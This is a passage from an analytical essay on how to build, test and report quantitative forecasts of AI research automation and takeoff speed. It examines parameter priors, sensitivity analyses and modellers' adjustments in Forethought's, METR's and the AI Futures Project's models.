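
It would be better to draw λ/β, λ and α, and calculate r, p and the speed-up from them. These three calculated values would then tend to be high or low together. The chance that all three are in the top third of their ranges is 4% if they are independent, but it would be 33% if α alone determined them.

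Independence, like uniformity, depends on the choice of parameters, so Jaynes's advice against assuming correlations without information about them does not settle which parameters to draw independently. For example, Forethought's independent draws of r and p imply a correlation of about 0.5 between the logarithms of p and β.

Forethought doubts that better sampling would change its conclusions much, because it is far more uncertain about the parameter values themselves. This is right for the chance that progress accelerates at all, which depends only on the distribution of r, but less convincing for the chance of ten years' progress in one year, which requires several parameters to be favourable at once.

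Discoveries made before full automation should also link the parameters. Forethought notes that if ASARA is good enough to speed up software progress 30-fold, earlier systems may already have sped it up tenfold and found many of the easiest improvements. Based on the numbers in Forethought's estimate of r, each extra order of magnitude of early progress brings the limits one order of magnitude closer and lowers r by about 0.17. It also cuts the initial speed-up by about two-thirds, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Yet the main simulation is as likely to combine the largest speed-up with the highest r and the most distant limits as with any other values.

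A high α raises both the speed-up and r. More useful AI can work against this link because it finds more of the easy improvements early, which lowers r for the largest speed-ups. A modeller who adds a single correlation between speed-up and r may therefore get its sign wrong, so it is safer to simulate the causes.

Forethought partly does this in a variant where AI's contribution grows over five years, so that each run uses up improvements on the way to full automation. Because the variant starts earlier, it has a higher median r (1.7) and a longer median distance to the limits (14 OOMs). The chance of at least three years' progress in one year barely changes, but the chance of at least ten years' progress nearly doubles, from 17% to 32%. Forethought attributes the more dramatic result to the new parameter ranges and says its overall conclusion survives, but the increase in the probability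 of the most extreme outcomes is substantial.

### Hard bounds

A log-uniform prior from 2 to 32 gives speed-ups between 16 and 32 a probability of 25%, and speed-ups between 32 and 64 a probability of zero. No evidence can raise that zero, because Bayes' rule updates a prior probability by multiplying it. If a company measured a 50-fold speed-up, the modeller would have to replace the prior.

Hard bounds make sense when logic or physics rules out the values beyond them. For example, the distance to the limits can't be negative. Neither the bound of 32 nor the lower bound of 2 has such a basis. If a modeller's ranges for four independent parameters are really 90% ranges, at least one true value will lie outside its range 34% of the time. A simulation with hard bounds omits those cases.

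Bounds can also determine a headline result. Forethought concludes that AI progress averaged over a year won't be 30 times faster without a major paradigm shift. Its model counts each order of magnitude of software improvement as one year of progress and assumes at most 16 orders of magnitude, so no run can contain more than 16 years of progress. Forethought openly explains this reasoning and acknowledges that the model will underestimate the chance of extreme outcomes in both directions. But the 16-year limit is assumed, so running more simulations can't test whether 30 years of progress is possible.

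Replacing the bounds with tails solves this problem but creates a smaller one, because a few extreme draws can then dominate an average. With the fat-tailed curve for the initial speed-up described above, the mean is infinite. Percentiles are still usable because they depend much less on the far tail.

### Simulating from the prior

It is hard to judge whether a distribution for r or p is reasonable just by looking at it. *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) recommends a prior predictive check, in which the analyst draws parameters from the prior, simulates data from the model and compares the results with expert knowledge. According to *Visualization in Bayesian workflow* (2017), the simulations should include some extreme but plausible results and no completely implausible ones. The check tests all the priors together because priors that are sensible individually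 can jointly imply implausible results. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) gives the example of a regression in which the implications of the same independent priors change as the number of variables grows.

For a takeoff model, the best such check is against the past. Suppose labour and experiment compute both triple every year, and software doubles every three months (a 16-fold increase each year), as Forethought assumes for recent years. The equations then give the rate of software progress a year later. The table uses Forethought's medians for λ and α and assumes that r had the same value in the past.

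| r | Growth in software now | Growth a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16-fold a year | 4-fold a year |
| 1.2 | 16-fold a year | 15-fold a year |
| 3.6 | 16-fold a year | 57-fold a year |

The median value of r in the Forethought model easily fits the fairly steady record of software progress that Cunningham and colleagues describe. The values at either end of the range don't, because they imply that progress would have changed speed dramatically within a year. A modeller who interprets the range as uncertainty about past returns should therefore narrow it. However, r describes research after full automation, with fixed hardware, and returns may change by then. The extreme values could still be right, but the modeller would need to explain what would change returns so much.

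Simulated futures can also expose some errors. At the fastest end of Forethought's ranges (a speed-up of 32, r at 3.6, p at 0.6 and limits 16 orders of magnitude away), the first doubling of software takes about three days and the eleventh takes three and a half hours. A company could hardly train and test a new AI that fast. The fault may be in the model rather than the prior. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) treats a prior as a testable part of a model, but one that has observable implications only in combination with the other parts. In *The experiment is just as important as the likelihood* (2019), simulated results for a balloon-pumping task became much more reasonable once the simulation included the design of the experiment.

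The equivalent here is to include the time needed to train new AIs. Forethought has a variant in which companies use some of their software improvements to shorten training, so the pace changes more gradually. Its results are almost the same, with a 57% chance of at least three years' progress in one year and a 19% chance of at least ten. The main conclusions therefore don't seem to depend on the impossible runs.

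For most of the future, nobody can say which simulated histories are absurd. A sceptic might reject every draw in which AI makes ten years of progress in one year, and an enthusiast every draw in which it stalls, but both would be putting their conclusion into the prior. *Bayesian Workflow* also describes choosing a prior for the outcomes and deriving the parameters' joint prior from it, which would be circular here for the same reason. A prior predictive check can rule out priors that contradict the record of human research or leave no time for necessary steps. It can't show how much a 900-fold increase in labour would speed up research, or how far software is from its limits, because no record contains either.

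## Testing and reporting what the guesses do to the forecast

A modeller who has chosen a distribution for every input can run the model and get a probability. To find out how much that probability depends on guesses, the modeller can first change one input at a time, keeping the others at their central values. The modeller can then vary all the inputs together, as in a Monte Carlo simulation, and work out which ones account for the spread in the results. The third test is to change the equations. A conclusion that holds in all three tests is worth reporting as a finding, and any other conclusion should be reported with the assumption it depends on.

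Forethought's model suits these checks because it has only four uncertain inputs and its code is public. Its headline result is about a 60% chance (57% before rounding) that AI makes more than three years of progress within one year, and about a 20% chance (18% before rounding) that it makes more than ten.

### One input at a time

Forethought plots simulations with three values each for the initial speed-up, r and the limits of software. The table below shows the results of applying its equations to all four inputs, using the ends of each range. Each entry is the number of years of ordinary AI progress made in the first year after full automation. With every input at its median, the result is 4.4 years.

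| Input changed | Result at the low end | Result at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| r (0.4 to 3.6) | 1.0 | 11 |
| Initial speed-up (2 to 32) | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Distance to the limits (6 to 16 OOMs) | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| p (0.15 to 0.6) | 4.3 | 4.5 |

Only r can produce ten years of progress by itself. When r starts at 3.6, software reaches its limits in about eight months, so total progress stops at 11 years.

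The limits have almost no effect in this table because r is set to 1.2 in that row. At higher values of r, they largely determine the result, as described earlier. Changing one input at a time misses effects like this, where one input matters only when another is high.

### All the inputs together

To see how much one input contributes to the spread, a modeller can split the simulations into thirds by that input's value, let the other inputs vary, and compare the results. The next table does this with Forethought's equations and ranges, keeping p at its median because it makes little difference, and rounding to the nearest 5%. The calculation is approximate, but its totals are within about a percentage point of both headline figures.

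| Input | Third of the range | Chance of three years in one | Chance of ten years in one |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.4 to 0.8 | 5% | 0% |
| | 0.8 to 1.7 | 70% | 5% |
| | 1.7 to 3.6 | nearly 100% | 50% |
| Initial speed-up | 2 to 5 | 45% | 15% |
| | 5 to 13 | 60% | 20% |
| | 13 to 32 | 70% | 20% |
| Distance to the limits | 6 to 9.3 OOMs | 55% | 0% |
| | 9.3 to 12.7 OOMs | 60% | 20% |
| | 12.7 to 16 OOMs | 60% | 35% |

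The chance of ten years of progress in one year depends mainly on r and the limits. If the limits are less than 10 OOMs away, software can't improve by ten years' worth at any speed, which rules out 40% of the simulations. In the rest, with a median speed-up, r must start above about 2.2 if the limits are 11 OOMs away, and above about 1.5 if they are 16 OOMs away.

The initial speed-up matters much less to this figure than the one-at-a-time table suggests. Raising it from 2 to 32 increases the chance of ten years in one from about 12% to about 21%. If r is high, progress soon becomes very fast from any starting speed, and if r is low, progress slows before reaching ten years' worth. The speed-up has a larger effect on the chance of three years in one, which rises from about 40% to 73% over the same range.

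Someone who doubts the 20% figure should therefore examine r and the limits most closely. The estimate of r starts from a single measured growth rate in computer vision, and the estimate of the limits is mostly guesswork.

### Different equations

Forethought also tried two changes to the model's form. One is the retraining variant mentioned earlier, in which companies give up one doubling of software to halve the length of training whenever the pace doubles. If the pace would double every five doublings of software without this change, it doubles every six with it.

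The results change by only one or two percentage points, which may be noise, since the unmodified model gave 57% and 18% in the main results but 56% and 17% in this comparison. Retraining matters so little partly because it also slows the decline in simulations with a low r, where companies can train for longer as the pace falls.

The other is the gradual-boost version, which raises the chance of ten years of progress in one from 17% to 32% but also uses more generous values for r and the limits. Putting those values into the original model gives a chance of a little over 40%, so the inputs account for the whole increase and the gradual boost reduces the chance. Davidson confirmed in a discussion of the paper that the gradual version produces a slower takeoff if its inputs stay the same. A modeller who changes equations and inputs together should also report the effect of each change separately.

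Both versions assume an elasticity of substitution (σ) of exactly 1 between labour and experiment compute, which is the assumption critics dispute most. At σ = 0.95, with equal weights, the 900-fold increase in labour would give a speed-up of about 6.4 instead of 7.7. Labour's weight in research would also fall from 0.5 to about 0.41, lowering the median r from 1.2 to just under 1. Together, these changes would bring the chance of three years of progress in one below half. At σ = 0.71, the value from American manufacturing, hardly any simulation would show that much progress.

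The model also leaves out growth in compute, which would speed up progress. When a commenter asked about this, Davidson estimated that tripling compute would make the later part of the episode two to three times as fast. He thought that ten years of progress would then take six months instead of twelve, but that the full twelve months might still bring only about eleven years of progress, because progress slows quickly once r is below 1.

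Several years of progress in one year is therefore a real possibility, but to call it probable, a modeller has to assume that labour can replace compute almost as easily as the Cobb-Douglas form implies.

### A parameter that moves the date by 21 years

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and a forecast can depend heavily on one that few readers notice. In a February 2026 research note, METR points to the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which determines whether each doubling in the length of task that AI can complete takes more or less progress than the last. Changing this factor could move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

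Small changes in such a factor compound. Suppose that AI needs 15 more doublings of task length to automate coding and that the next one takes four months. If every doubling takes four months, AI automates coding in five years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, that falls to 2.6 years, and if each takes 5% more, it rises to 7.2 years. The actual range is wider, partly because a slow forecast runs into the 2030s. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that he expects growth in compute and research staff to slow a lot by then.

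METR's note describes a simpler model that has eight parameters and doesn't use task length. It assumes that AI automates a fraction f of research tasks while people do the rest. If the automated tasks take almost no time, people get through the work 1/(1 − f) times as fast: twice as fast when f is 50%, and 100 times when f is 99%. The fraction rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, but never reaches 100%. Its median forecast is 99% automation in 2032.

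This forecast is much steadier. In METR's sensitivity analysis, only two parameters change the date much: β, which measures how much harder ideas become to find, and the amount of extra effective compute AI needs to automate more tasks. Even a β of 0.9, near the top of its range, delays the median only to 2034. The balance between labour and compute hardly affects the date, because both grow quickly in the years before automation.

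The eight inputs are still guesses, which METR describes as educated ones taken from other models and from asking around. No one can test the model on the past either, because AI automated very little research before 2025. But companies could measure the most important inputs by running trials of how much AI speeds up research now, repeating them with later models, and counting the tasks that AI takes over each year.

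METR made three assumptions that slow the forecast down, including the limit on full automation, but it also set σ at 1, which speeds the forecast up, so the result shouldn't be treated as a cautious minimum. METR argues that σ has little effect while the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold. That argument is reasonable for the years before full automation, but it doesn't cover the 900-fold jump that Forethought assumes at the start of takeoff.

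The simpler model mainly omits research taste. The AI Futures Model needs about six more parameters to represent taste, and modest changes to them determine whether a taste-only singularity occurs. METR avoids those guesses and so makes no claim about takeoff. The simpler model is better for forecasting when AI will automate research, because its result depends on fewer guesses and researchers could check the ones that matter. Forecasting what happens after that requires a model that includes taste, and the steadiness of the simpler model's forecast doesn't support the result.

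### Curves that no data could choose

In a 2025 critique of the AI 2027 models, the pseudonymous writer titotal focused on the same growth assumption. Lifland had given a 45% chance that the length of tasks AI can do would grow faster than exponentially, even without AI speeding up research. titotal objected that the assumption had no empirical support, that the chosen curve was arbitrary, and that the modellers had replaced a fit to benchmark scores with their own judgement.

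Lifland agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, though he found titotal's alternative less plausible. He argued that nobody could validate every part of the model with data and still include all the factors that matter. He had a strong case for using judgement on the benchmark, because one possible fit to the data levelled off at a score of 0.5, although people had already written reference solutions that scored 1.0.

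When data is lacking, a modeller can reasonably choose a growth curve by judgement, but should also show the forecast under other curves. Lifland's reply included such a comparison. His updated models gave a chance of roughly 25% to 40% that a superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2027, and he said that the chance would fall a lot, but stay above 10%, for someone confident that growth was not faster than exponential. An early arrival was therefore a serious possibility under either assumption, but its probability depended on which one the modeller chose, and the available data couldn't show which was right.

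Another commenter suspected that the modellers had tuned the parameters until the results matched their intuitions. Lifland said he had tried not to but had probably done so to some extent, and he agreed that the number of free parameters was a reason for distrust. Modellers can limit such tuning by writing down each input and the reason for it before they see the forecast, then publishing any later changes.

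Varying the stated inputs would not have exposed the largest problem in the AI 2027 timeline model. At its median settings, that model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder with the disputed curve and September 2028 with ordinary exponential growth, a difference of 20 months. The AI Futures Model gives December 2031. Its developers attribute the five-year delay from January 2027 to the following changes:

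| Change from the AI 2027 model | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | about 2 years |
| Experiment compute becomes an input | about 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | about 1 year |
| Other revised parameter values | about 1 year |

Much of the two-year delay in the top row came from correcting mistakes. The old model's developers had unknowingly left out diminishing returns to software research, and a bug had exaggerated how much AI would help in the meantime. A sensitivity analysis can only test the assumptions that modellers know they have made, so modellers also need outsiders to read the equations and the code. Lifland told AXRP that Peter Johnson had pointed out problems with the timelines model before titotal did, and that the team changed the model in response to some of titotal's points. Lifland still thought titotal was too dismissive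 of this kind of forecasting.

### Adjusting the answer after the run

Modellers don't always accept their own model's output. In December 2025, Lifland published the results of the AI Futures Model with his parameters, alongside the probabilities he actually believed. The table shows how long he expected AI to take to get from automated coder to superintelligence.

| Time taken | Model's output | After Lifland's adjustment |
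|---|---|---|
| Under one year | 26% | 30% |
| One to three years | 17% | 30% |
| More than three years, or never | 57% | 40% |

The adjustment changes the top row only slightly, but it moves the probability that takeoff lasts more than three years from above 50% in the model's forecast to below 50% in Lifland's.

Lifland gave two main reasons. The model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which take longer than software improvements but could matter within a few years. It also doesn't let companies move to research that needs less compute once they have plenty of AI labour. He thought unknown mistakes in the model probably made its takeoff too fast, but that these two omissions mattered more.

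He moved the forecast date of the automated coder the other way, from late 2030 to mid-2032, to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. Kokotajlo also delayed his date and made takeoff faster, and said he trusted the model less on takeoff than on timing.

These are sensible reasons, and publishing both sets of numbers lets readers see how much judgement has changed the result. But readers can't examine the 17-point increase in the chance of takeoff within three years as they could a parameter, because no calculation connects chip factories to 17 points rather than 5 or 30. The model gives Lifland a starting point and a record of his reasoning, but his final forecast depends more on his judgement than on the simulation, so the 60% is best cited as his opinion. A better long-term solution would be to add the missing factors to the model, as Davidson did for hardware in 2023,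 and see whether the result changes by as much as Lifland expects.

The developers have since revised their dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two ways to estimate the effective compute that an automated coder needs, one based on how much AI speeds up work and the other on AI revenue. These make the forecast less dependent on task length, a dependence that METR had criticised. In November, the AI Futures Project published another update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

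In the December model, takeoff tends to be faster when the automated coder arrives earlier. In 17% of all its simulations, and 35% of those in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, better taste alone speeds up research at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 model. Kokotajlo doubted the link, because a later start would give companies much more compute to use when takeoff began. The 30% and 60% are older than all of these updates, so combining them with the new dates requires checking whether Lifland still holds them.

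A reader also can't work out the length of takeoff by subtracting one median date from another. Lifland told AXRP that his median dates were about 2032 for an automated coder and 2036 for superintelligence, four years apart. But his median for the time between them was two years, with a one-in-five chance of about ten years or more. When distributions have long tails, the gap between two medians can differ from the median gap, so a modeller should report the length of takeoff separately.

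### The dispute over false precision

A commenter on Davidson and Houlden's paper argued that its equations, statistics and length were out of proportion to the evidence. Some inputs were guesses from a handful of people, and the commenter found no argument ruling out much larger gains from, say, better data. The commenter feared that busy readers would take the formality as a sign of strong evidence, especially since the paper claimed to evaluate "exactly how dramatic" an explosion would be. Another commenter compared the method to calculating the area of a square to ten digits when its side is known only to within 10%.

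Davidson replied that the model was four lines of code and that most of the paper's length came from examining each input from several angles. The summary rounded its results to one significant figure and warned readers not to trust the exact numbers. Leaving out the simulation would have hidden what his guesses implied and stopped others from trying their own. He removed the word "exactly" and added more warnings about the limits of software. He also accepted that the uncertainty about those limits was much larger than the range in his simulation.

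Davidson is right that a vague forecast would contain the same guesses in a form that nobody could check. The calculations in this section were possible only because Forethought published its equations and ranges. But rounding doesn't resolve the commenter's main worry. Readers would take "about 60%" to be accurate to within a few points, even though a different but defensible prior for r could change the answer by tens of points. Warnings that the numbers are rough don't help much either, because they apply equally to every input, so readers can't tell which one to question.

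### What to report

A modeller can give readers that information by labelling each input according to its source:

- **Measured:** someone observed the quantity itself, under conditions close to those in the forecast.
- **Analogical:** the value comes from a different field or setting that the modeller argues is similar.
- **Elicited:** people gave the value in answer to a question, which the modeller should publish with their answers.
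- **Guessed:** the modeller chose the value without any of these.

If an estimate passes through several steps, its label should include the weakest step. The modeller should also publish the code so that readers can replace a whole distribution or equation and find mistakes like those in the AI 2027 model. Finally, the report should give the value of each input that would reverse the main conclusion. The table does this for Forethought's claim that more than three years of progress in one year is probable. Each row except the last three moves the centre of one range and keeps its proportional width the same. The last three rows use fixed values.

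| Input | Value used | Label | Value that brings the chance below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | Measured, then adjusted by analogy and guesswork | About 1.0 |
| Initial speed-up | 8 | Elicited, then lowered by guesswork | Between 4 and 5 |
| Distance to the limits | 11 OOMs | Analogical and guessed | None between 6 and 16 |
| p | 0.3 | Guessed | None between 0.15 and 0.6 |
| σ | 1 | Guessed, and not varied | Just below 1 |
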